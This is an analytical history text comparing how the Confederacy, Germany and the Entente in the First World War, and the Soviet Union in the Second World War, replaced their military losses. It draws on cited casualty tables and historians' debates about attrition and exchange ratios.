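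Grant had larger sources of reinforcements. He turned the heavy-artillery regiments that guarded Washington into infantry and took troops from another Union army near Richmond. In mid-June he crossed the James River and began the siege of Petersburg, which held Lee in place for nine months. By late September Lee was complaining to his government that he got "no additions."

The Confederacy was short of soldiers well before it had run out of men. In December 1864 General Kemper, who was responsible for reserve forces in Virginia, believed that 40,000 men aged 18 to 45 in that state alone were outside the army, more than Lee had lost in the Overland Campaign. Some were exempt because of their work, and others were avoiding service. General Cobb wrote from Georgia the same month that it would take the whole army to enforce the draft.

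### Numbers or will?

When Lee surrendered at Appomattox in April 1865, he told his soldiers that they had yielded to "overwhelming numbers and resources." This explanation may be right, though white Southerners also had a reason to like it, because it let them accept defeat without admitting that they had fought badly or for a bad cause.

McPherson calls Lee's explanation external because it depends on a comparison with the enemy. According to internal explanations, the Confederacy lost because of its own weaknesses, such as quarrels between the states and the central government, resentment of the draft among poorer whites, or lack of commitment to the new nation. McPherson objects that the North had similar problems. It had larger riots over conscription and a powerful opposition party, and until the autumn of 1864 its soldiers deserted at about the same rate as Confederate soldiers. If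 the North had lost, historians could have used the same divisions to explain its defeat.

The best-known internal account is *Why the South Lost the Civil War* (1986), by Richard Beringer and three co-authors. They argue that Confederate nationalism was too weak to survive repeated defeats. Southerners shared their history, heroes and most of their constitution with the enemy, and many came to see military failure as a sign that God was against them. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, the Confederacy kept about 400,000 men on its rolls almost to the end, but 40 per cent of its soldiers east of the Mississippi deserted in the autumn and winter of 1864–65.

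In January 1865, the Confederate army had 400,000 men on its rolls but only about 200,000 present. Some of the missing men were sick, wounded or in Union prisons. The Union had absentees too, with about 960,000 men on its rolls and 620,000 present. Its advantage was therefore 2.4 to 1 on the rolls and 3.1 to 1 among men present. If the Confederates had kept as large a share of their men present as the Union did, they would have had nearly 60,000 more.

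Gary Gallagher, another historian of the war, replies that most white Southerners remained determined until their armies could no longer protect them. The timing of the desertions mostly supports him. Confederates endured more than three years of heavy losses and a series of serious defeats before mass desertion began. Soldiers also left because their families were hungry or a Union army was approaching their homes. Still, 40 per cent desertion over the autumn and winter, much of it months before Lee surrendered, is hard to reconcile with the claim that morale stayed high until almost the end.

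### The election of 1864

Superior numbers helped the Union only as long as Northern voters supported the war, and by August 1864 many were tired of it. Grant had lost 55,000 men without taking Richmond, and Lincoln expected to lose the November election. McPherson thinks that Lincoln would have lost an election held in August, and that the Confederacy might then have won its independence. Sherman captured Atlanta in early September, Sheridan won three battles in the Shenandoah Valley, and Lincoln was comfortably re-elected.

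The Union had about the same advantage in manpower in August 1864 as in November, so numbers alone cannot explain why Northern opinion recovered. The war had killed a much smaller share of Northern men than of Southern men, but Grant's losses still threatened the Northern government, though not its reserves of manpower.

A victory for Lincoln's opponent, General McClellan, would not necessarily have saved the Confederacy. McClellan had publicly made reunion a condition of peace, and he would not have taken office until March 1865. By then the Confederate army might have been too weak to hold out, although the prospect of a negotiated peace would probably have kept some soldiers from deserting. Superior numbers also contributed to the victories that secured Lincoln's reelection. Sherman could take about 100,000 men into Georgia because Grant had enough troops to keep Lee occupied in Virginia,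 and the Confederacy could not reinforce both places from the same reserve.

The Union would very probably have failed with only as many men as the Confederacy had. It had to conquer a country of 750,000 square miles, guard the railways behind its armies and attack in several places at once, while the Confederates could win by surviving until the North gave up. McPherson concludes that the Union needed its superiority in men and resources, but that this superiority alone does not explain its victory. Beringer and his co-authors found that no Confederate army lost a major battle for lack of arms or other essential supplies. If they are right, numbers may have mattered more than resources, though Lee blamed both for his defeat.

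## Why did the Entente outlast Germany in 1914–1918?

The Entente, an alliance of France, Britain and Russia, went to war in 1914 with the Central Powers, chiefly Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire. Italy joined the Entente side in 1915 and the United States in 1917. According to *If Only This War Would End* (Zroka, 2013), by 1918 the countries fighting Germany had about 1.27 billion people, counting their colonies, while the Central Powers had 156 million.

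That ratio of 8 to 1 greatly exaggerates the Entente's advantage, because most of the 1.27 billion lived in colonies that sent relatively few soldiers to Europe. The contest was much closer on the Western Front, where France and Britain had roughly 85 million people at home and Germany had 67 million. If reserves and yearly intake were in the same proportion, the break-even exchange ratio was about 1.3 French and British losses per German loss. Adding the United States raises it to about 2.8.

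### Germany's losses and recruits

Germany went to war with about 3.8 million men under arms, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. British analysts estimated that each year's class of recruits yielded about 500,000 fit men.

The table shows Germany's losses. The death figures are calculated from running totals in Whalen's *War Losses (Germany)* (2014). The figures for wounded come from the German army's medical report, the *Sanitätsbericht*, as given in Library of Social Science's *German Casualties of the First World War*.

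| Calendar year | Deaths | War year (from August) | Wounded treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 143,000 | – | – |
| 1915 | 486,000 | 1914–15 | 1,579,000 |
| 1916 | 335,000 | 1915–16 | 1,398,000 |
| 1917 | 308,000 | 1916–17 | 1,303,000 |
| 1918 | 350,000 | 1917–18 | 1,406,000 |

The deaths column adds up to 1.62 million, but later research puts the total at 2,037,000. The wounded column counts cases rather than men, and Prost (2014), in *War Losses*, warns that hospitals often counted a man again when he moved from one to another.

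With about 1.4 million cases a year, each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of wounded who returned to the army meant 140,000 more men a year. If three quarters returned, Germany permanently lost about 350,000 wounded a year, plus about 465,000 dead and 230,000 missing or captured. These losses totaled roughly a million men a year, twice the yearly intake.

Germany covered part of the gap by calling up its recruits early. Zroka notes that every man of military age had been called up by mid-1915, and that the army then took several classes of teenagers in quick succession. This enlarged the army for a time but added no one to the total supply, because a boy sent to the front in 1917 could not be a new recruit in 1918.

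### Attrition as a plan

Both sides turned to attrition only after failing to break through the trenches, and in 1915 the attackers usually lost far more men. Krause (2015) reports in *Western Front* that the French lost about 200,000 men in one offensive in Champagne early that year, and the Germans only 80,000.

Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, hoped to make the French repeat this at Verdun. He would threaten a fortress they could not give up, then let them wear themselves out trying to save it. The best-known evidence is a memorandum that he said he had given the Kaiser around Christmas 1915. It appeared in his memoirs after the war, and no original has been found, so many historians suspect that he wrote it afterwards to make a failed attempt to take Verdun look like deliberate attrition. Krause nevertheless accepts that killing French soldiers was the original purpose.

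The Battle of Verdun began in February 1916 and lasted ten months. Krause puts the killed and wounded at about 300,000 on each side, while Whalen gives only 200,000 for the Germans. Equal losses would have favoured Germany if France had been its only enemy, because Germany had far more people. But Germany was also fighting Britain and Russia, so it needed to lose fewer men than France.

In December 1915 Joffre, the French commander, agreed with the British on a joint offensive on the Somme in 1916, as part of an Entente effort to destroy the German and Austro-Hungarian armies. Verdun drew off so many French troops that Haig, the new British commander, had to provide most of the force. He wanted a deep advance as well as heavy German losses, so he spread his artillery over too many lines of trenches. On the first day, 1 July, the British lost 56,882 men, including 19,240 dead.

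Krause estimates that the whole battle cost the Entente 600,000 men, two thirds of them British, and the Germans about the same. Other estimates of German losses run from about 430,000 to 680,000, partly because historians disagree about how many lightly wounded men to count. The Entente therefore lost between 0.9 and 1.4 men for each German. Since the break-even ratio for France and Britain was about 1.3, it is unclear which side the battle brought closer to exhaustion.

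### How the British tried to count German reserves

A general who relies on attrition needs to know how many men the enemy has left. Halewood's *'A Matter of Opinion'* traces the British attempts to find out. The first, in the winter of 1914–15, was mostly political. Kitchener, the war minister, wanted to keep his new army out of battle until it was ready, so he told his director of military operations to prove that Germany would run out of men within months. The director did so, but later admitted that he could as easily have argued the opposite.

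More serious analysts used the German census of 1910 and the casualty lists that Germany published almost daily. The Prudential insurance company put the lists on punched cards, one for each casualty, and sorted the cards by machine. Civilian statisticians generally trusted the lists, while army officers thought the reported losses suspiciously low.

The lists now seem to have been late rather than false. They showed 1,159,005 killed by 31 July 1917, according to *The Enemy's Lost 4,000,000*, a wartime newspaper report. That fits the running totals behind the table above, which were 964,000 at the end of 1916 and 1.27 million at the end of 1917, although both counts miss deaths that researchers found later.

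In May 1916 the government set up the Enemy Personnel Committee, a group of statisticians and staff officers. Halewood shows how much it had to guess. It had no German figures for men unfit to serve, so it borrowed from French experience, although the French admitted that they did not know exactly how many men they had drafted themselves. The committee concluded that Germany had started with 11.2 million usable men and had permanently lost 2.6 million by the end of May. It thought Germany could still find 2.7 million reinforcements:

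- 1 million men already training in depots
- 500,000 from the next class of recruits
- 500,000 if the government raised the age limit to 50
- 700,000 from industry.

At the average rate of loss since August 1914, about 118,000 a month, these men would have lasted until the spring of 1918. The committee said that Germany could fight on for more than a year, and perhaps two. This was a good forecast, but the committee had so little confidence in its figures that the forecast hardly influenced strategy. Nobody welcomed it either, because it implied that victory would take several more battles on the scale of the Somme.

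Haig preferred the estimates of his own intelligence chief, Charteris, who assumed that every German division leaving the line exhausted had lost 3,200 men. Charteris also used each recruit class's share of the prisoners to judge how much of that class Germany had used up. From 3,669 men captured in July 1917, he concluded that the whole 1918 class was already in service. German figures later showed that this class accounted for only 4.7 per cent of that month's losses. The sample was probably misleading because Germany was sending its newest recruits to the British front, where the fighting was hardest.

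On 19 June 1917 Haig told ministers that Germany was within six months of exhausting its manpower if the fighting continued at the same intensity. He wanted permission for the Flanders offensive now known as Passchendaele or Third Ypres. Robertson, the head of the army, supported the attack but had already suppressed a written version of the claim because he did not believe it. Lloyd George, the prime minister, did not believe it either. In his memoirs he called the argument for attrition fallacious and said that Germany still had abundant manpower in 1916. But in 1917 he had no better estimate with which to refute Haig, and in July he gave way. Ministers also approved the attack because they feared that the French army, which had just suffered widespread mutinies, would collapse if the British did nothing.

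British and German losses at Passchendaele were about even, according to Krause, and Germany did not run out of men. But in January 1918 Haig told Lloyd George that Germany was down to its last reserves and that a full offensive would be a desperate gamble for Germany. In *The Western Front, 1918*, Beckett, Bowman and Connelly (2017) think this optimism helped Lloyd George justify giving the Western Front a lower priority. Haig's army was 70,000 men short at the start of the year, while more than 600,000 trained soldiers were in Britain.

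### The campaigns of 1918

Russia's exit from the war let Germany move troops to the Western Front, where the number of German divisions rose from 147 in October 1917 to 191 by 21 March 1918, when Germany began its offensive. Zroka puts the opposing armies at 3.4 million Germans and 3.7 million Allied soldiers. Ludendorff, who by then effectively ran the German war effort, wanted to win before the Americans arrived in large numbers.

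In March 1918, seventy-six German divisions attacked twenty-six British ones. On the first day the Germans lost 39,929 men and the British 38,512, according to Beckett and colleagues, but 21,000 of the British losses were prisoners, so the British probably had the heavier irrecoverable losses. By early April the offensive had cost Germany between 230,000 and 300,000 men, including many of its specially trained assault troops. It had gained a great deal of ground but had not split the British from the French.

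In April 1918, Germany lost about 120,000 more men in a second offensive, in Flanders. It had more riflemen in the west than its enemies at the start of the month, but few replacements for those it was losing.

In May and June, the Germans attacked the French on the Aisne and advanced about thirty miles in three days before French and American troops stopped them. About half a million Americans were now in France, twice as many as in March. Influenza then spread through both armies and hit the Germans harder, because years of short rations had weakened them.

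Ludendorff's last offensive failed on its first day, 15 July 1918. Three days later the French counter-attacked and forced him to commit most of his remaining reserves. By then, a million American soldiers had arrived in France to reinforce the Entente.

On 8 August 1918, British, Australian, Canadian and French troops attacked near Amiens with more than 500 tanks. They had located 95 per cent of the German batteries beforehand, and they took the Germans completely by surprise. Large numbers of Germans surrendered.

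In September 1918, the Allies kept attacking at different points so that the Germans could not concentrate their reserves. Ludendorff had expected the fortified Hindenburg Line to hold through the winter, but the Allies broke it within days.

The Germans retreated through October and into November, until the armistice on the 11th. Zroka estimates that they suffered close to 400,000 casualties in the last six weeks. By the end, some regiments had almost no men left.

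Between March and November 1918, the German army suffered about 225,000 casualties a month, while the American force in France grew by about 220,000 a month, from a quarter of a million to more than two million. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some of the German wounded returned and many of the Americans were not combat troops. But Germany had no similar reserve. Its next class of recruits was under eighteen and could not fight before the autumn. Britain alone sent 544,000 men to the front between 21 March and the end of August, more than Germany gained from a year's class.

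Ludendorff broke up some divisions to reinforce others, but many battalions still shrank to a few hundred men. In the final months the army also lost men to surrender and evasion of duty, so a lack of recruits explains only part of its decline.

### Did attrition fail?

Winston Churchill, a minister for much of the war, argued in *The World Crisis* that the Entente's attacks wore down its own armies faster than Germany's. *Secrets of the War*, a 1927 newspaper account of the book, gives his totals for the Western Front as 7.73 million French and British casualties and 5.38 million German, or 1.44 for each German casualty. Churchill also claimed that in every British offensive, the British suffered at least three casualties for every two German ones.

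Niall Ferguson revived the argument in *The Pity of War* (1998), using deaths on all fronts. By his figures, the Central Powers killed about 35 per cent more men than they lost. Prost's newer totals of 5.65 million Entente dead and 4.41 million Central Powers dead reduce the margin to 28 per cent.

Death tolls are better evidence than Churchill's casualty totals, which depend on counts of the wounded. James Edmonds, the British official historian, objected that the German figures left out many lightly wounded men. Prost shows that the French count is also uncertain, since 4.19 million medical evacuations could mean 2.8 to 3.6 million wounded men, depending on how many were wounded more than once.

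Attrition could have worked even if Churchill and Ferguson are right about the losses, because the exchange ratio may still have been below break-even. Russia alone had more people than all the Central Powers combined, so the Entente could easily sustain a ratio of 1.3.

Churchill's case is stronger for France and Britain alone. A ratio of 1.44 is above their break-even ratio of about 1.3, so by his figures they would have run out of men before Germany if they had fought it without other allies. Deaths on all fronts give a more favourable result. France and the British Empire lost 2.36 million men and Germany 2.04 million, a ratio of 1.16, which is slightly below break-even. France bore the heaviest burden and was in no position to win a war of attrition by itself. Prost estimates that the war killed 16.8 per cent of the men France mobilized, 15.4 per cent of Germany's and 12.3 per cent of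 Britain's.

Totals for the whole war are also a poor measure of the attrition battles because they include earlier losses. France had about 310,000 dead in the first four months, when infantry charged machine guns across open fields, and 349,000 in 1915, so nearly half its dead fell before Verdun. According to Krause, French casualties in 1916 dropped to little more than half the previous year's level, while German losses on the Western Front doubled. The exchange ratio was still poor in some battles, but the trend was against Germany.

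### Men, food and guns

Germany was short of supplies as well as men. The Allied naval blockade restricted its imports, and by 1918 its army lacked food, fuel and horses. In March the Allies had three times as many machine guns as Germany, five times as many motor vehicles and fifty times as many tanks, according to Zroka. One German division reported in October that it was 165 machine guns short, but by then the army had too little ammunition even for its remaining weapons, so another half million recruits would have been badly armed as well as hungry.

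Allied methods had improved too. At Amiens the British combined infantry, tanks, aircraft and well-aimed artillery far better than they had on the Somme. The German offensives had made their task easier by moving German troops out of strong fortifications and into makeshift trenches on a longer front.

These advantages help explain why the Allies could break German positions so quickly, but manpower still mattered. Most of the gap in equipment already existed in March, when the Germans were advancing. Between March and August the Germans lost their lead in riflemen and used up their reserves. On the Hindenburg Line they had strong defences again, but too few fresh troops to meet several attacks at once. Even poorly equipped extra men would have been useful there. If France and Britain had had only Germany's population and no American reinforcements, they would probably have run out of men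 first.

Three years of attrition had not broken the German army by the start of 1918. Its deaths had fallen in 1917, when it was mainly defending in the west, and in March 1918 it was nearly as large as the armies facing it. It declined rapidly only after it attacked. The high command chose to attack partly because the monarchy might not survive a compromise peace, and partly because it knew the Americans were coming. The prospect of American reinforcements therefore weakened Germany before most of them had reached France, because it helped push Ludendorff into an offensive that used up the men he needed for defence.

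## How did the Soviet Union replace its losses in 1941–1945?

When Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, the Soviet armed forces had about 4.8 million people in service, and they took in another 29.6 million during the war. The table shows what became of these 34.5 million. Its figures come from a 1993 study by a team of Russian officers under General Krivosheev, available in English as the National Ground Intelligence Center's *Classification of secrecy has been removed* (1996).

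| What became of them | Millions |
|---|---|
| Died | 6.9 |
| Missing or captured | 4.6 |
| Discharged wounded or sick | 3.8 |
| Transferred to industry and other departments | 3.6 |
| Convicted, deserted or removed for other reasons | 2.8 |
| Still in service, July 1945 | 12.8 |

The discharged include 2.6 million people left disabled. Adding them to the dead, missing and captured brings the irrecoverable losses to about 14 million.

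In June 1941 the Soviet Union had about two and a half times as many people as Germany, but it soon lost much of this advantage. Luka Bilić, an amateur historian, estimates in *Mobilization, evolution and sustainability of Soviet army and war effort* that the German advance took away a third of Soviet manpower. That would leave about 130 million people under Soviet control in 1942, or 1.6 times Germany's 80 million. Romania, Hungary and Finland, which fought on Germany's side, added about 35 million, making the two sides nearly equal in population. The Red Army was still larger than the forces facing it, partly because Germany had other fronts to man and its allies sent relatively few troops.

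The yearly intake of recruits was smaller than the size of the country suggests. Bilić thinks about 2 million boys a year still turned eighteen in unoccupied territory, but a conscription order of July 1942 points to far fewer. *Soviet Replacement/Reserve Units* (Art, 2021), a forum thread of translated archive documents, gives the order's terms. The State Defense Committee, the small group around Stalin that ran the war, told the army to conscript everyone born in 1924, whatever their job, and divided 650,000 recruits among the army, the navy and the security troops. Some of the class may already have been in uniform, and others may have been unfit or exempt. Even so, the Soviet Union probably gained only a few hundred thousand more recruits from that class than Germany did from its own, which had about 600,000 boys.

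### New divisions and march companies

The Red Army sent men to the front in new divisions and brigades, or as replacements for units already there. In 1941 it relied mainly on new units. Only 126,000 replacements reached the fronts in July, while 2.3 million men went into new units. Shchadenko, the official in charge of replacements, reported that by March 1942 the front had received 4.4 million men in new divisions and brigades and 3.4 million as replacements.

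Because the Germans had surrounded and destroyed whole divisions, the Soviet army had little choice but to form new ones instead of sending replacements to the old. It filled the new divisions largely with reservists who had trained in peacetime. The Germans captured another half million reservists before they could join their units.

Replacements travelled to the front in march battalions, temporary units of about 1,000 men that broke up on arrival. In August 1941 the State Defense Committee ordered 2,000 of these battalions by the end of the year, but it required weapons for only 750,000 of the 2 million men. Training regiments could supply at most 100,000 replacements a month, so the Committee ordered 18 new training brigades. Each was to have at least 1,600 standard rifles, although its full allowance was 11,812. Untrained recruits were to get six to eight weeks' instruction, and future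 sergeants three months.

In September the army switched to smaller march companies, with 254 men each in the infantry. The interior of the country sent the fronts 272,000 replacements in December and an average of 483,000 a month from January to April 1942. Another wartime report gives more than 750,000 for both January and February. Art suspects that this report counts some men twice, because on 1 February the Committee demanded at least 300,000 replacements a month, which would be an odd target if more than twice as many were already arriving.

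The haste left replacements badly trained, and in March 1942 the Committee accepted the fronts' complaints about this. It blamed the military districts, which gave priority to forming new divisions, and the fronts, which often sent new arrivals straight into battle. It cancelled most of the 50 divisions and 100 brigades it had ordered a few weeks earlier, so that the districts could concentrate on training. It also told the fronts to give replacements only to units withdrawn to rest, where the new men could get to know the others before they fought.

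Training remained short. From April to June 1942, about 1.15 million men left replacement units that held around 550,000 at any one time, so the average stay was about six weeks.

A later page of the same thread (thorwald77 and others, 2021) shows where the field army got its men in the first half of 1942.

| Source | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New units and formations sent to the front | 1,126,696 | 22% |
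| The fronts' own hospitals and replacement units | 1,223,417 | 24% |
| Replacements from the interior | 2,688,566 | 53% |
| Total | 5,038,679 | |

By Krivosheev's figures, the army lost about 3.4 million men in the same six months, 1.5 million of them irrecoverably. Arrivals exceeded losses by about 1.6 million. The army probably grew by less than that, because some men left for other reasons and others may have been counted twice. But the field army was still expanding during a half-year that included heavy defeats at Kharkov and in the Crimea.

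### Other sources of men

Hospitals were the largest source of experienced soldiers. Military doctors treated 14.7 million cases of wounds, burns and frostbite, and returned the patient to duty in 10.5 million of them. That is about one return to duty for every three people mobilized. Many soldiers returned more than once, and in October 1945 the forces still included 1.2 million people who had been wounded at least twice. A wounded soldier spent an average of 76 days in hospital, so someone hit at the start of a summer offensive might be back by autumn.

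Women serving in the armed forces also freed men for the front. Bilić says more than 2 million served, but most estimates are nearer 800,000. Many worked in medical, signals and anti-aircraft units, and some fought as pilots, tank crew and infantry.

The army also exchanged recruits for trained men serving elsewhere. Of the 650,000 recruits born in 1924, it sent 200,000 to the navy, the security troops and the Transbaikal Front, which guarded the border with Japanese-held Manchuria. In return, these forces sent 200,000 trained men to the field army. The exchange did not increase the total number of troops, but it put trained soldiers into battle while the eighteen-year-olds learned their duties in quieter postings.

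In the second half of 1944, prisons and labour camps supplied about 8,700 men a month, including convicts sent directly to the front. Military courts also suspended the sentences of about 400,000 soldiers and sent them to fight in penal units.

As the Red Army advanced, it gained men for further advances by conscripting them in the territory it recaptured, much as the Union had gained Black soldiers. Some were soldiers whom the Germans had cut off in 1941 and 1942, and about 940,000 men listed as missing returned to service. In 1944 alone, the fronts drafted 1.46 million men in recaptured areas. One contributor to the forum thread estimates that the army obtained at least 3 million men from all sources that year, not counting the youngest class of recruits. By that estimate, nearly half came from recaptured areas.

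By early 1945 there was little Soviet territory left to recapture. The replacement service had sent out about 242,000 men a month in 1944, including 192,000 replacements. Its head, General Smorodinov, now expected to receive no more than 140,000 a month until recruits born in 1927 finished training in June. He needed at least 200,000 extra men for the next four months and asked the government to release them from industry. Industry and other civilian employers still had 4.3 million draft-exempt men, 1.8 million of them under 35. The army was struggling to fill its ranks even as it was winning, partly because the government chose to keep these men in civilian work.

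### Losses by year

The table compares Krivosheev's figures for the Soviet forces with German deaths on the Eastern Front. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated the German deaths from a sample of personnel records. His figures for 1945 do not separate deaths in the east of Germany from those in the west.

| Year | Soviet irrecoverable losses | Share missing or captured | Soviet wounded and sick | German deaths in the east | Soviet losses per German death |
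|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 (from 22 June) | 3.14 million | 74% | 1.34 million | 0.30 million | 10.4 |
| 1942 | 3.26 million | 47% | 4.11 million | 0.51 million | 6.4 |
| 1943 | 2.31 million | 16% | 5.55 million | 0.70 million | 3.3 |
| 1944 | 1.76 million | 9% | 5.11 million | 1.23 million | 1.4 |
| 1945 | 0.80 million | 9% | 2.21 million | – | – |

The last column overstates the exchange ratio because the Soviet figures include prisoners who survived, while the German figures exclude surviving prisoners and the losses of Germany's allies. Correcting for these omissions would lower the ratio most in 1944, when the Red Army took far more prisoners than before. The ratios for 1941 and 1942 would still be far from one to one.

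By population, the break-even loss ratio was about 2.5 for the whole Soviet Union and 1.6 for the part outside German occupation. The Red Army's loss ratio was far above both in 1942. Germany's deaths in the east that year were slightly fewer than the number of German boys who came of age. Counting its disabled and its losses elsewhere, Germany was using up its reserve, but slowly. Soviet losses exceeded the yearly intake by at least 1.3 million, even using Bilić's generous estimate of 2 million recruits. At these rates, the Soviet Union would have run out of men first.

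The exchange ratio then fell sharply, mainly because the Germans stopped capturing whole armies. About 2.3 million Soviet soldiers went missing or became prisoners in 1941, but fewer than 170,000 in 1944. An advancing army can also recover its wounded, whereas a retreating one often has to leave them behind. Total Soviet casualties, including the sick, rose from 7.4 million in 1942 to 7.9 million in 1943, but irrecoverable losses fell by nearly a million.

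History of War's *The Price of Victory* notes that the latest official Russian work puts the overall ratio at only 1.1 Soviet losses for each German loss. This near-even ratio is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures. Counting the Germans who surrendered when the war ended would lower the ratio, but those surrenders resulted from the victory, so they do not help to explain it.

### How many Soviet soldiers died?

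Krivosheev's official total is 8,668,400 military deaths. His team started with the 11.44 million soldiers who had died, gone missing or become prisoners, then subtracted the 940,000 missing men who later rejoined the army and the 1.84 million prisoners who survived the war. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* uses a higher figure of 11.9 million irrecoverable losses, which apparently also includes the half million reservists captured before they joined their units.

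Most of the count is based on reports that units sent during the war. Surrounded units often sent none, so the team calculated about 1.16 million of the 1941 losses from the known size of the lost units and from German records. It then compared its count of 11.44 million with the registers of local draft offices, which listed 12.4 million notices of dead and missing soldiers. The team attributed the difference to duplicates, for example when a family moved and a second office received a notice for the same man.

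Wartime records give the official figures some support. Another forum thread, *Russian Military losses*, quotes a report in which Shchadenko told Stalin in February 1943 that the army had lost 5.95 million dead and missing. Krivosheev gives 6.4 million for the same period, so he did not just take the lowest figures available. But both counts would be too low if units had hidden their losses.

Boris Sokolov, Krivosheev's best-known critic, argues in *The Losses of the Red Army During the Great Patriotic War, 1941–1945* (2023) that commanders understated their losses because they risked punishment for heavy losses but not for false reports. His example of the siege of Odessa in 1941 is convincing. The official figure for killed and missing is 16,578, but the Romanians took about 16,000 prisoners. That would leave fewer than 600 dead after more than two months of fighting.

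Sokolov's calculation for the Battle of Kursk is weaker. The Central Front, a Soviet army group, began with 738,000 men on 5 July 1943 and reported 34,000 casualties in a week. It should have had about 704,000 men left, but the official figure was only 645,300. Sokolov suggests that the missing 58,700 were mostly dead or captured. Adding them to the official count would give about 74,000 irrecoverable losses. The Germans took fewer than 12,000 prisoners in the sector up to 20 July, so at least 62,000 men would have died, compared with 18,561 reported wounded and sick. In most battles, the wounded outnumber the dead by two or three to one. The gap may show that the reports were incomplete, but many of the missing men were probably wounded, transferred or left out of the second count.

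Sokolov's total of 26.9 million military deaths has the same weakness. He took the ratio of dead to wounded in November 1942, a month with few prisoners and, he believes, unusually good records, and applied it to the whole war. This gives about 500,000 deaths in an average month, or some 23 million before he adds deaths in captivity. That total is far more than the 14.7 million wounded whom hospitals treated. His estimate also implies that at least 40 million Soviet soldiers and civilians died, while most demographers accept 26 to 27 million.

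Igor Ivlev, another Russian researcher, started with regional memorial books, which list the names of nearly 17 million soldiers who did not come back. He added 15 per cent for those the books had missed and, after adjustments, arrived at 19.4 million. Elsewhere he estimated 21 million from the notices in draft offices. He assumed that the 12.4 million notices covered only Russia and added an estimate for the other Soviet republics, whereas Krivosheev's team compared the same number with losses for the whole country. Both of Ivlev's estimates may count some men more than once, because more than one region may have recorded the same man.

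The official figure of 8.7 million military deaths is probably too low, since Odessa is unlikely to have been the only battle with deaths missing from the count. But the demographic total of 26.9 million must also include millions of civilians who died from hunger, massacre and forced labour, so the true number of military deaths is likely to be much closer to the official figure. A higher military death toll would make the Soviet Union's larger population more important to its victory.

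### How Germany replaced its losses

Germany also raised large numbers of replacements. The table gives rounded figures for all fronts from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a study of the German war economy.

| Year to the end of May | Men taken in | Irrecoverable losses | Strength at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 2.0 million | 0.6 million | 8.6 million |
| 1943 | 1.8 million | 0.9 million | 9.5 million |
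| 1944 | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 9.1 million |

The German armed forces took in far more men than they lost until the spring of 1943, despite the defeat at Stalingrad. They could not keep this up, because each year's class had only about 600,000 boys. Most recruits were therefore older men drafted from civilian jobs, and drafting them could enlarge the army only once. By 1944 intake had fallen below losses, and Germany was also fighting in Italy and about to fight in France.

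These figures are consistent with the argument of the historian Gregory Liedtke, who disputes the claim that Soviet numbers simply overwhelmed the German army. According to *Enduring The Whirlwind*, Globe at War's review of his book, Liedtke finds that Germany could "regenerate its forces to a remarkable degree" between June 1941 and June 1943. He thinks German divisions in the east were usually much stronger than historians suppose, and blames many of Germany's failures on poor decisions about where to send men and equipment.

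The reviewer thinks that Liedtke proves only part of this. Liedtke counts men and working tanks but says less about training, leadership, and whether the divisions had the fuel and trucks to use them. His study also ends just before the Battle of Kursk, before Germany began losing men faster than it replaced them, so it provides little evidence about 1944. It does give good reason to doubt that a shortage of men caused the German failures at Moscow and Stalingrad.

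### What did superior numbers achieve?

Manpower reserves mattered most in the first eighteen months of the war. In 1941 the Red Army's irrecoverable losses equalled almost two thirds of its strength when the war began. It survived because the country was large enough to supply millions of reservists and to give the army room to retreat while it formed them into new divisions. These reserves were useful only as long as the soldiers kept fighting and the state kept functioning, and neither was certain in 1941.

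After that, the Soviet Union won by losing fewer men for each enemy loss. Its commanders learned to concentrate their forces, avoid encirclement and surround German armies. Soviet factories supplied more tanks and guns, and American trucks sent under the Lend-Lease aid programme helped the infantry keep up with an advance. The Germans also had fewer experienced men and too many fronts to defend. Between 1942 and 1944 Soviet irrecoverable losses fell by almost half, while German deaths in the east more than doubled.

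Late in the war, the Soviet advantage in men was smaller than the size of the country suggests. Sokolov quotes strength returns showing that the 31st Army's four rifle divisions had only about 3,500 men each in April 1944, when a full-strength division had more than 9,000. The 31st Army received 12,000 replacements in May, as the Red Army prepared for its summer offensive in Belorussia. The Soviet high command could leave divisions weak for months and refill them before a major attack. Germany was now losing more men than it took in, so it could strengthen one sector only by weakening another.

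## How did states at war divide people between the army, the factory and the farm?

In early 1945 the Red Army was short of replacements, yet millions of draft-exempt men were still in civilian jobs. The government could have drafted many of them, but the army also needed what they produced. Drafting another worker strengthens an army while the state has workers to spare, but past some point it weakens the army because too few people remain to arm and feed the soldiers.

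The table illustrates this with invented figures. A state has 10 million able-bodied adults, of whom 4 million must stay in civilian work to keep the population alive. The government divides the other 6 million between the army and war work. One war worker can keep one soldier armed and fed, and a soldier without proper weapons or rations is worth a quarter as much as one who has them.

| Soldiers (millions) | War workers (millions) | Soldiers with full supplies (millions) | Soldiers without (millions) | Fighting strength |
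|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If a state has 6 million people to divide between the army and war work, and each soldier needs one war worker, an army of 5 million is no stronger than an army of 2 million, because only 1 million workers are left to supply it. In general, if N people are available and each soldier needs k war workers, the largest army the state can fully supply is N / (1 + k), which in this example is 3 million. Better machinery that let each worker supply two soldiers would raise that to 4 million, the same gain as having 2 million more people.

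Real states can exceed this limit for a while by using up what they already have. In *The USSR and Total War*, Harrison (2005) distinguishes the minimum needed to replace an army's losses of men and weapons from the minimum needed to keep the civilian population alive and its machinery in repair. He thinks the Soviet economy was too small to meet both in 1942. The army grew that year, while the population and the stock of machines and buildings shrank.

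### Soviet workers

The figures below, in millions, come from Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 49.3 | 36.9 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 31.3 |
| Defence industry | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Civilian industry | 12.0 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Construction, transport, trade and services | 18.8 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
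| Armed forces | 5.0 | 7.1 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Total | 86.8 | 72.9 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.1 |

Between 1940 and 1942 the Soviet workforce fell by 32 million, largely because the Germans had overrun areas where many workers lived. The armed forces still more than doubled in size, and their share of the workforce rose from 6 per cent to 21 per cent.

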